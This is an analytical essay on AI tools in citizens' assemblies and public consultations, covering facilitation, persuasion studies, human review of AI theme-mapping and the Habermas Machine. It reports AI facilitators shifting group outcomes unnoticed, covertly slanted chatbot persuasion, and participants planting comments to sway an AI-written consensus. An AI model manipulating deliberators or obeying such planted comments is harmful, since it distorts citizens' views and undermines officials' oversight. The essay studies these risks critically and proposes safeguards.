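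Participants did not seem to notice when the AI facilitator shifted the result, and they trusted the process more in the conditions where it did. They preferred the facilitated rounds and often said that the AI had made everyone feel heard, but participation did not become more balanced. The three people in a group sent 14 messages between them on average, down from 15, and the summarising AI wrote 186 words to their combined 128. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey to check the AI would therefore have been wrongly reassured.

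### Participants who game the system

People can also deliberately misuse these tools. A language model receives both its instructions and participants' comments as text, so a comment addressed to the model can change its summary in a way it would never change a human note-taker's. Researchers have begun to study this, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes tests of comments written to sway an AI-drafted consensus statement. Participants could also exploit an honest AI facilitator, since anyone who learned that it repeats concrete figures would have a reason to propose an extreme one early.

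Public consultations received floods of comments before language models were in wide use. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them from mass campaigns, in which an organisation gives supporters a template to send in. Spangher and colleagues dealt with this by grouping near-identical texts and analysing one example from each group. This works when the template is visible, but it fails if a language model words every letter differently.

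In the bus consultation, 2,000 machine-written letters demanding more parking would bring the total to 12,000 comments. Parking would become a major theme, with about 17% of all comments, and the hospital's share would fall from 2% to 1.7%. Even if the tool filed every letter correctly, its summary could misrepresent what residents think. Only screening at intake could reveal this, because checking the summary against the comments would show no error.

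### What a persuasive facilitator could do

Whoever configures a facilitator could also tell it to favour one side. How much damage that could do depends on how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. Across 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds on British policy questions or, in the last experiment, to raise money. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and raised more than three times as much for a charity the canvassers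 had fundraised for in the past.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters they had coached against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard many false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up (a correlation of 0.05).

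This suggests a simple safeguard for AI facilitators: capping the length and frequency of their messages. The facilitators in the DeepMind study had no such cap, and one wrote nearly six times as many words as its group. The same evidence also means that organisers shouldn't count on members to spot a facilitator's false claims. The effects faded a lot with time. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. That is more reassuring for an election campaign that starts early than for an assembly that votes soon after its discussions, since the influence need only last until the vote.

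These systems argued openly for a side. A biased facilitator would presumably hide its bias, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something similar in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. On a panel of 40, the hidden persuasion would shift less than half a vote and the open persuasion about eight.

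Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. Assembly members have much less of that protection. They are scheduled to discuss the disputed policy for hours, so a slanted facilitator would have far more chances to influence them than a chatbot that has to wait for the subject to arise. But members also hear from experts and each other, and could notice if the AI treated two sides differently. The effect of a covertly biased facilitator could plausibly fall anywhere between the two results, and neither experiment shows where.

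Doubts about AI persuasion outside the laboratory apply less to assemblies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees strong results in studies but no evidence of a matching effect in real politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues note that one of the main obstacles is getting people to spend 14 attentive minutes in a text conversation without pay, but assemblies pay their members and keep their attention for days.

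Simon also separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Under this distinction, a campaigner's chatbot that argues honestly is acceptable, but a facilitator that argues for a side is not, even if its arguments are honest, because members accept its prompts and summaries on the understanding that it is neutral.

### Whoever owns or configures the model

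A council that hires an AI facilitator also takes on the choices of the company that built the model, the vendor that packaged it and the official who wrote its instructions. Models differ in how persuasive they are, which a council comparing prices would probably not consider. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

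Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same AI systems, the companies that supply them could decide which positions the models will generate arguments for. In deliberation the equivalent decisions are smaller and harder to see, such as whether a summary leads with costs or with the people affected, or how many people must raise a point before it becomes a theme. Weinberg objects that private firms make such decisions without any democratic mandate, and compares this to privatising election infrastructure. Vendors can also change a tool without asking, so a council that tested its AI facilitator in March might run an assembly in May with one that behaves differently.

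I know of no need to suppose bad faith here; the DeepMind study found shifts that no one had intended.

### The same mistake in every assembly

Suppose 100 towns each hold an assembly on the same national question. If each has its own human facilitator, some will tilt the discussion one way and some the other, and much of the tilt will cancel out across the country. If all 100 use the same AI model with the same settings, they may all tilt the same way, which statisticians call correlated error.

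The effect is easy to calculate. Let each facilitator's tilt vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two facilitators' tilts. The average tilt over n assemblies then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If σ is 5 percentage points and n is 100, the average tilt is typically about 0.5 points when the facilitators are independent (ρ = 0) and about 3.6 points when ρ = 0.5. Adding another thousand assemblies would barely reduce the 3.6-point tilt. In that case, a government that treated 100 matching results as 100 separate pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident.

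Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. All the models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* under-represented self-described minorities, so a majority vote among them could easily repeat the error. Using several copies of one model helps even less. In one set-up in *The Deliberative Illusion*, the majority view of a group of AI agents matched the underlying model's own answer about three-quarters of the time.

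A mistake that an AI makes in every assembly is easier to detect than the varied, undocumented habits of 100 human facilitators, and it needs fixing only once. This advantage exists only if someone compares results across assemblies, which a person checking one town's output can't do.

### People distort debates too

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that human facilitators and note-takers are not neutral either. A facilitator calls on confident speakers more often. A tired note-taker writes down the points that were easiest to follow or that they agreed with. The debaters and canvassers in Hackenburg's study were less persuasive than the AI, but they still shifted people's views by 7 to 8 points, so a human facilitator with an agenda could also do harm.

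Few studies compare AI and human facilitators directly, and those that do show little advantage for people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) gave 281 live groups a task in which members held different pieces of information and had to pool them to choose the best city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final choice. Earlier research cited in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found no significant difference between AI facilitation and facilitation by a participant assigned to the role. How AI compares with trained facilitators, the kind that a good assembly hires, is still an open question. The DeepMind study had no human facilitators, so there is no human result to compare with its 5.5 points.

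AI can also protect dissent that people would suppress. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups of senior and junior members in which an AI posted its own counterarguments. This made junior members more satisfied and less marginalised. When the AI instead rephrased and posted their private messages, they felt less ownership of what it wrote, and seniors often discounted messages they knew came from an AI.

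Human note-takers can distort a discussion too, so removing the AI would not remove the distortion. That doesn't show that the two kinds of distortion are equally bad. A biased note-taker affects one table, where people can see who is taking the notes, while a biased model may affect every table in the country. The DeepMind participants also liked the model they used.

Weinberg proposes that independent testers check whether AI tools preserve dissenting and uncommon contributions at rates comparable to human synthesis. Tools that failed could not be used in public deliberation. For the bus consultation, testers would give the same comments to a team of analysts and to the software, then count how many of the 200 hospital comments each report reflected. If the analysts also left out most of them, the city would have less reason to review the software's work and more reason to change how it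 reads comments.

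## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The case for having people check AI also assumes that they will catch its mistakes. The most relevant evidence comes from tests of the two British government tools described earlier, the Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool and Consult. In both tests, people agreed closely with the AI. But many saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so their agreement could mean either that the AI was right or that they went along with it.

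### How the tools sort comments, and how testers score them

Both tools first propose a list of themes, which staff edit. They then label each response with every theme on the list that it raises. Their makers call these steps theme generation and theme mapping. Errors in the first step carry over into the second because the AI can't apply a theme that isn't on the list.

Testers score the mapping with a number called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures. For a single comment, precision is the share of the AI's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the AI chose. F1 is their harmonic mean:

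F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the AI assigns themes A and B to a comment, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Precision is 1, because the reviewer agrees with both of the AI's themes. Recall is 2/3, because the AI missed C, so F1 is 0.8. Testers average F1 across all comments.

The score would also be 0.8 if the AI had chosen three themes and the reviewer two. F1 measures how closely two sets of answers agree, and it doesn't show which set is right.

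### The transport department's blind and live tests

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes two kinds of test. In the blind tests, people analysed about 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's work, and the testers compared the two sets of results. In the live pilots, the tool analysed the responses first. Staff then read a random sample of the responses and edited the tool's list of themes, and on some questions social researchers also corrected a sample of its mapping. The testers compared the tool's original output with the edited version.

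| | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% (11 questions) | 90% (32 questions) |
| Mapping F1 | 0.75 (11 questions) | 0.93 (7 questions) |
| Mapping precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Mapping recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The tool scored much higher when people edited its answers than when they wrote their own. One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and the department acknowledges this risk. Nearly all of the difference in mapping is in precision. People working from scratch did not choose about 29% of the themes that the tool attached, but people who started from the tool's answer removed only about 4%. A theme that is loosely relevant to a comment is easy to leave in place. Some researchers in the pilots did complain that the tool would "read too much between the lines".

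A more favourable explanation is that people who work from scratch get tired and overlook things. Some of the tool's extra themes may therefore have been correct, and the live reviewers may have kept them for that reason.

The theme lists also give reason to doubt that reviewers catch the errors. Suppose that staff in the live pilots would have found 100 themes by reading everything themselves, and that the tool found 75 of them, as in the blind tests. For the tool to score 90%, the edited list must have contained about 83 themes, so staff would have restored only eight of the 25 that were missing. The live score can't confirm the department's claim that with human review the chance of finding every main theme approaches 100%, because it treats the edited list as complete and so doesn't count themes that both the tool and the staff missed.

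These calculations wrongly assume that the two kinds of test were equally hard. The mapping tests used different questions. Many of the live responses were about booking driving tests, while most of the blind ones came from surveys of paid online workers. In the blind mapping tests the tool had to apply themes that other people had written, whereas in the pilots it applied a list it had drafted itself. Online workers supplied many of the answers used to score the tool in the blind tests, so their mistakes counted against it. The department also upgraded its models between pilots. The gap between 0.75 and 0.93 therefore doesn't measure anchoring alone.

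The department's consultation on a national transport strategy allows a closer comparison because it appears in both kinds of test. On three of its questions, the tool found 64%, 78% and 82% of the themes that researchers had found independently. Across 19 questions in the live pilot, it scored 84%. The gap is smaller here but in the same direction.

The department also measured how well people agree with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On one of the strategy questions, two researchers working separately had a kappa of 0.77, and the tool's kappa with the human answers was 0.60. On a survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine, the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.75, and the tool's kappa with people who had edited its answers was 0.92. Although each human comparison used only 50 responses, the tool's agreement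 with people was well below the human baseline when they had not seen its answers, and well above it when they had edited them.

The tool slightly outperformed the human baseline on all eight questions that online workers had analysed, but those workers did not agree with each other much (kappas of 0.34 to 0.54). The blind evidence supports the claim that the tool is about as consistent as paid online workers, which is narrower than the department's conclusion that it performs comparably to human experts. The tool did worse in the only blind comparison with two of the department's own researchers.

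Anchoring also seems to affect people who check other people's work. For two other questions, each researcher analysed one question alone and then reviewed 10% of the other's answers. They reported agreement of 0.99, compared with 0.77 when they worked separately. The questions differed, and these two may have been easier, but the higher agreement probably also reflects reviewers' tendency to agree with a finished answer.

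### Consult and the benefits consultation

The Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, describes a much larger test in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025). In that test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation about health and disability benefits. For each response, the reviewer saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed any they disagreed with.

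In the first phase of the test, two reviewers separately checked the same 17,000 responses. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the second phase, a single reviewer checked each of 70,738 responses.

In the second phase, Consult's F1 against the reviewer was 0.816, and the reviewers left its answer unchanged for 73% of responses. In the first phase, the two reviewers' F1 against each other was 0.710, and they gave identical answers for 65% of responses. The Incubator concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process, because Consult's answers matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' answers matched each other.

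The design favours Consult because both reviewers started from its answer and edited it separately. Suppose a comment raises four themes, A, B, C and D, and Consult ticks A and B. The first reviewer adds C and the second adds D. Each reviewer's F1 against Consult is 0.8, but their F1 against each other is only 0.67. Consult therefore looks more reliable than either reviewer, although it found half of the themes and each reviewer found three-quarters.

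The same thing can happen when Consult makes plain mistakes. Suppose each reviewer independently catches a share c of them. On the comments with mistakes, a reviewer ends up agreeing with Consult in 1 − c of cases. Two reviewers agree with each other if both catch the mistake or both miss it, which happens in

c² + (1 − c)²

of cases. The first number is larger whenever c is below one half. If reviewers caught 40% of Consult's mistakes, for example, each would agree with Consult on 60% of these comments and with the other reviewer on only 52%. So the result that the Incubator treats as evidence of quality is also what we would see if reviewers were missing most of the errors.

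We would also see this result if Consult made no errors and reviewers differed only in how they read ambiguous comments. The Incubator rightly says that mapping is subjective. The result does count against the possibility that Consult often made obvious mistakes that most reviewers noticed. In that case, both reviewers would usually have made the same corrections and agreed with each other more than with Consult.

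Comparing scores from different phases is also a problem, most clearly in a smaller test on responses submitted through a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below their score of 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator takes the two phases together as a sign that Consult matches human agreement and may surpass it. But when a score nearly doubles between phases, something other than the tool's reliability has probably changed, such as the wording of the themes or how much the reviewers edited, so the human baseline from the first phase is a poor standard for the second-phase score.

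The reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds per response, which is not necessarily careless. Responses that took 10 to 20 seconds had 33 words on average, which most adults can read in about eight seconds. The remaining time is enough to look over the ticked themes, but not to think carefully about every unticked one. Still, the reviewers did more than approve what they saw. They added 19,047 themes, removed 6,498, and spent longer on long responses.

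The test provides little evidence about minority views. The Incubator checked whether reviewers' edits changed the ranking of themes, and found that themes moved half a place on average. It left out themes attached to fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because a small change in a rare theme's count can move it several places. That is reasonable if officials only want to know which concerns were most common. But the 200 comments about the hospital in the bus consultation are 2% of the total, so this analysis would have excluded them.

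Reviewers could choose "None of the above" for a response that raised a topic missing from the list, and they did so for 4.5% of responses. The Incubator takes this as reassurance that the list had no common gaps. In the city's consultation, 4.5% would be 450 comments, more than twice the number about the hospital. A hospital comment might not even get this label, because a reviewer with 19 seconds could easily accept "community impact" as close enough if the tool had already ticked it.

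The Incubator also found that accuracy was almost the same for respondents who reported a disability (F1 of 0.819) and those who did not (0.815). This comparison has the same weakness, because it would miss any bias that the reviewers did not correct. The transport department's check is better designed because the human analysts worked blind. It covered 3,612 responses and found no consistent pattern of lower accuracy for any group, although all the respondents came from a survey website and very few were over 70 or lacked formal qualifications.

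In an earlier test of Consult, six Scottish Government experts checked its mapping of the consultation on cosmetic procedures (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). They changed the mapping for 40% of the answers. On one question, their edits reversed the order of the top two themes, cutting the first from 318 responses to 250 and raising the second from 277 to 329. If the experts were right, a minister who read only Consult's version would have seen the wrong theme ranked first.

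The experts also marked 793 responses as "Other", for a reason not on the list, while Consult used the label only 47 times. They later found that an earlier, longer list of themes from Consult covered most of these reasons. The themes had been dropped when Consult condensed the list or when staff edited it. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the AI's original themes more. That may be fair for the longer list, but people who have just decided to trust a tool more will probably check it less carefully next time.

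### What happens when people see the answer first

To measure anchoring properly, researchers have to give people the same comments with and without the AI's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did this with 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources, material much like an assembly's. Five people labeled each excerpt using a list of 20 themes that community workers had drawn up. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers also ran smaller versions with another model and with conversations from Boston, and recruited 410 people in all.

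Without suggestions, only 40% of GPT-4's labels matched the choice of a majority of the five people, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the researchers scored its labels against the unaided answers, and 0.79 when they scored the same labels against the answers of people who had seen its suggestions.

Anchoring also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Without suggestions, people found "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated. With suggestions, they found it in 19, tying it for second. A city official reading the second version would form a different view of what residents cared about, even though five people had checked every label.

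Seeing the suggestions made people more confident in their answers, but not faster. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they seemed. Presentation mattered more. When the AI's choices were already highlighted on the screen, as Consult's ticks are, all five people agreed with 38% of the AI's labels, compared with 8% without suggestions.

These participants were online workers with no connection to the communities, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist the suggestions better. The labels were also open to interpretation, so people may have shifted partly because the AI taught them how to use an unfamiliar list. But consultation themes are open to interpretation too, and the effect was very large. F1 rose by 0.32, more than the transport department's gap of 0.18, so anchoring could plausibly account for all of that gap, although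 nobody has shown that it does.

Research on automation bias in other fields finds similar behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In Consult, a reviewer can accept an answer immediately, but has to read through a list of themes to improve it. Reviewers who volunteer to try a new AI tool are also probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

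People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. They can follow its wrong advice, as when an analyst leaves a wrong theme ticked, or they can fail to act because it gave no warning, as when nobody notices that the hospital theme is missing. Experiments often test only the first kind. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, so the choice of reviewers matters. The design could not measure the second kind of error, which is more important for minority views.

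The best-known argument that human oversight doesn't work is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. One of its two criticisms is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

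The second criticism is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame from the managers who chose it to the junior staff who operate it. In a consultation, an official could announce that staff had reviewed every response, and an analyst who had spent 19 seconds on each would be held responsible for whatever went wrong.

Much of Green's evidence comes from harder tasks than sorting comments. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant can't look up what that person will do next year, whereas an analyst can read the comment on the screen. Green also mentions an exception in which staff at a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Consultation staff could therefore do better than Green's argument suggests, although most people in Schroeder's experiment went along with the AI even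 with the full text in front of them.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) accept much of the same evidence and say overseers can fail because they rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. They still think oversight seems preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. That makes sense if the review is cheap and nobody removes another protection because of it, but neither condition is safe to assume in a council that bought the tool to save staff time.

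### Making review more effective

The simplest way to reduce anchoring is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Doing this for every comment would cancel most of the savings, but a sample would be enough to measure the tool's accuracy. Unaided participants in Schroeder's experiment took about 54 seconds per excerpt. At that speed, two analysts could each label 200 comments in about three hours, and the city would learn how well they agree with each other and with the tool. Doing the same for all 17 questions in the benefits consultation would take about 100 hours of analyst time. The reviews the Incubator organised would have taken about 550 hours at the median speed, and they couldn't measure accuracy independently of the tool's answers.

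Other changes to the interface are less certain to help. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or offering alternative labels, so that the reviewer has a real choice. The transport department tried using its model's confidence but found that it was near its maximum for every label, including those that reviewers thought wrong. The department now suggests sending a comment to a person when several models disagree about it. This would focus staff time on doubtful cases, but it would miss any mistake that all the models make.

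Explanations could even be harmful. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. So although the transport department's users liked being able to trace how the AI arrived at a theme, user satisfaction is a bad guide to whether an interface helps people catch errors.

#### Random spot checks

Random checks take less time than full review, but their value depends on the sample size and what reviewers see. The transport department has a calculator that estimates how many responses staff need to read to be about 95% confident of finding every main theme. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each raised by at least 5% of people, they need to read 120. Staff said they needed about 160 minutes to review 100 responses, so this would take a little over three hours.

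A sample of this size is much less useful for a theme raised by 2% of people. A sample of 120 would have a 91% chance of including at least one hospital comment, but only a 43% chance of including three or more. A reviewer who read only one such comment among 120 might well treat it as an individual complaint. The department's tool searches separately for rare themes, labelled "golden insights", and staff in the pilots kept most of those it found. But the blind tests did not score rare themes separately, so nobody knows how many the tool missed.

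The city could do better by sampling each neighbourhood separately. If the area losing its bus sent 400 comments and half of them mentioned the hospital, a random sample of 30 from that area would include about 15 that did. The same approach would work for comments in other languages and for comments the tool filed only under a vague heading.

Spot checks meant to measure accuracy must also be blind. After the benefits consultation closed, the Incubator had a reviewer check 200 more responses to each question, and Consult scored 0.849. This was a sensible test of whether late responses differed from early ones, but the reviewer was again assessing Consult's own answers, so a high score can't rule out anchoring.

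#### Planted errors

An auditor could plant errors to test compliance, and the results would also let an office estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and correct 300 real ones. If real errors are as hard to notice as planted ones, the tool made about 500 real errors, and about 200 are still in the data.

Schroeder and colleagues included two test questions with widely agreed answers among each person's 20 excerpts, to check that people understood the task. People got about 12% of these answers wrong, and AI suggestions did not significantly change that rate, even though they greatly changed people's other labels. An office that tested its reviewers by planting only obvious errors could conclude that they were alert when they were accepting almost everything plausible. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a hospital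 comment filed under "community impact".

#### Time, authority and built-in distrust

Reviewers also need enough time and the power to change the result. The Scottish reviewers said that approving the themes was exhausting and took longer than they had expected. They also worried about getting the list exactly right, because they couldn't edit it once the mapping began. An office could let reviewers reopen the list after a small sample has been mapped, when gaps are easier to see. It would have to budget for running the tool again, or reviewers who find a missing theme late will be under pressure to ignore it.

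Green would put more of the responsibility on institutions. Green argues that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the decision in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and approve the justification. A promise that someone will look at the results wouldn't be enough. For a consultation tool, the evidence could be a blind test and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

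Similarly, some democratic theorists argue that people can trust institutions partly because the institutions are built on distrust. Elections, juries and courts of appeal are all designed for the possibility that the people in charge are incompetent or self-interested. A city could do the same by rotating its reviewers, publishing the share of errors they catch and letting residents appeal how it classified their comments. But with rotation, reviewers would leave just as they had learned how the tool tends to behave.

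Juries work partly because individual biases can cancel out, but reviewers who all start from the same AI answer share a bias, so adding more of them helps less. In Schroeder's experiment, taking the majority view of five people did not remove the AI's influence. Three reviewers who judge a sample without seeing the tool's draft would tell the city more than ten who each approve the draft.

The same distrust should apply to whoever runs the tests. The Incubator for AI built and evaluated Consult, and the transport department evaluated a tool it developed with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Both published enough detail for outsiders to find the weaknesses in their methods, which few vendors do. But a team that has spent months on a tool has little reason to choose the test most likely to embarrass it.

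## Whether an AI-assisted outcome still belongs to the citizens

Some democratic theorists would object to letting an AI tool write a citizen group's conclusions even if the tool passed every blind test and never lost a comment. Their objection concerns who makes the decision, so better accuracy doesn't answer it. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) cites the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who holds that democratic legitimacy comes from the people authorising decisions rather than from how good the decisions are.

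According to this argument, a collective decision binds people, including those who disagreed, because they made it or others made it on their behalf. The people who have to live with the decision can examine the reasons for it, and an identifiable person has to answer for it. If AI takes over any of this, the result no longer binds residents, even if they would have reached the same result without AI.

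An assembly's recommendations are rarely legally binding, but a council that adopts them will say that residents asked for them. People disagree about whether that would be true if AI helped produce the recommendations.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the hardest case, because the AI writes the group's conclusion. Its makers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their reading proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who meets each person privately. Participants never talk to one another. The process for each question takes about 15 minutes:

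1. About five people each spend five minutes writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long and usually gives a reason.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. DeepMind trained it on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.
3. A smaller model, called a reward model, takes each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
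4. The software counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and keeps the winner. It repeats the whole procedure to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank those winners themselves, and the same counting method picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The system drafts again, using the critiques as well as the original opinions, and the participants rank the new versions.
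7. They choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

The counting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. Suppose five members of the bus panel are considering three drafts. Draft A keeps the direct hospital bus, B replaces it with a shuttle, and C spends the money on the main routes. The reward model predicts that two members would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. B beats both A and C by three to two, so it wins, although only one member is predicted to rank it first. If no draft beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories. The rule also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because a model that writes 16 drafts will probably write several similar ones.

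Participants therefore vote on the statements with real ballots, but only after the reward model has voted on their behalf.

### What the experiments found

These were the main tests among the 5,734 UK participants:

| Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's statement or a human mediator's | 439 | People preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement or first statement | 1,692 | People preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
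| Revision that used the critiques or one that ignored them | 245 | Groups ranked the one that used them higher |
| Reading each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual assembly with a representative sample | 200 | Agreement rose, as it had in the main experiments |

The human mediators were not professionals. In each of 75 groups, the researchers picked one participant at random, trained them, and offered a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. The mediators' statements did not go through a round of critique and revision. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. They still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The result shows that the AI writes a better first draft than a motivated amateur, but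 the study did not compare it with professional assembly facilitators.

A separate group of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points after people used the system. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

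The researchers used software to place each text on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question, then calculated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority and the majority. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, and the revised statements gave them 36%. For example, if the minority sat at 20 on a 100-point line and the majority at 80, the first statement would land at about 63 and the revised one at about 58.

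So the minority's critiques changed the text. But the measure reflects only which way a statement leans, and a vague statement that gave nobody's reasons could score just as well. People's own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority side grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority side 20% to 26%.

The virtual assembly came closest to real use. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that assemblies normally hear. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the separate groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example,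 rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%.

A shared shift like this could come from good arguments or from a slant in the AI that every group encountered. The researchers tested whether groups moved further when the AI's statements leaned further, and found no significant link (p = 0.15). But the estimate was in the direction of a link, and with about 125 data points, the test could have missed a modest one.

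All of this evidence comes from the team that built the system. Oleart and Palomo Hernández report that it has run only in experiments and that its designers say they don't intend to use it publicly. Councils that want something similar would probably give instructions to a general chatbot instead. When Tessler and colleagues tried that with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, it did worse than their specially trained one.

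### Whether the participants are its authors

Authorship can't require citizens to write the words themselves, because many assemblies run by people would fail that test. At the European Citizens' Panels, convened by the European Union, facilitators summarised the discussions, and the organisers' staff combined the groups' proposals and wrote the final set that members voted on. Control is a more plausible standard. Members would need to have a say in the question, know what is in the text, and be able to change or refuse it.

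The Habermas Machine does best at giving participants the power to change the text. The experiment with the ignored critiques is good evidence of this. The system could have produced a second draft that only looked responsive, but people preferred the drafts that used what they had written. In two-thirds of rounds, participants also said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did.

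The participants had no say in the question. A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers screened them. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this puts the AI in charge of the political agenda. A model trained on past disputes will suggest the same disputes again, and it won't suggest reopening something that everyone regards as settled. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but the problem would be easy to fix, since a council or the participants could choose the question.

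A harder problem to fix is that participants never meet. Palomo Hernández argues that the design confines people to writing and rating opinions in private. In their article, Palomo Hernández and Oleart call this "deliberation without citizens", in which people change their minds because an algorithm calculated what they will accept, not because a fellow citizen persuaded them. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy of technology, denies in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that isolated exchanges with a machine count as deliberation at all. He thinks that friction between people, including emotional reactions, helps them understand each other's values. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another, so Sætra argues that it is hard to tell whether the system creates common ground or only an illusion of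 consensus.

Another objection comes from Habermas's own theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for good discussion, never as its goal. On this reading, a system that optimises for consensus misapplies the theory by treating a precondition as the goal.

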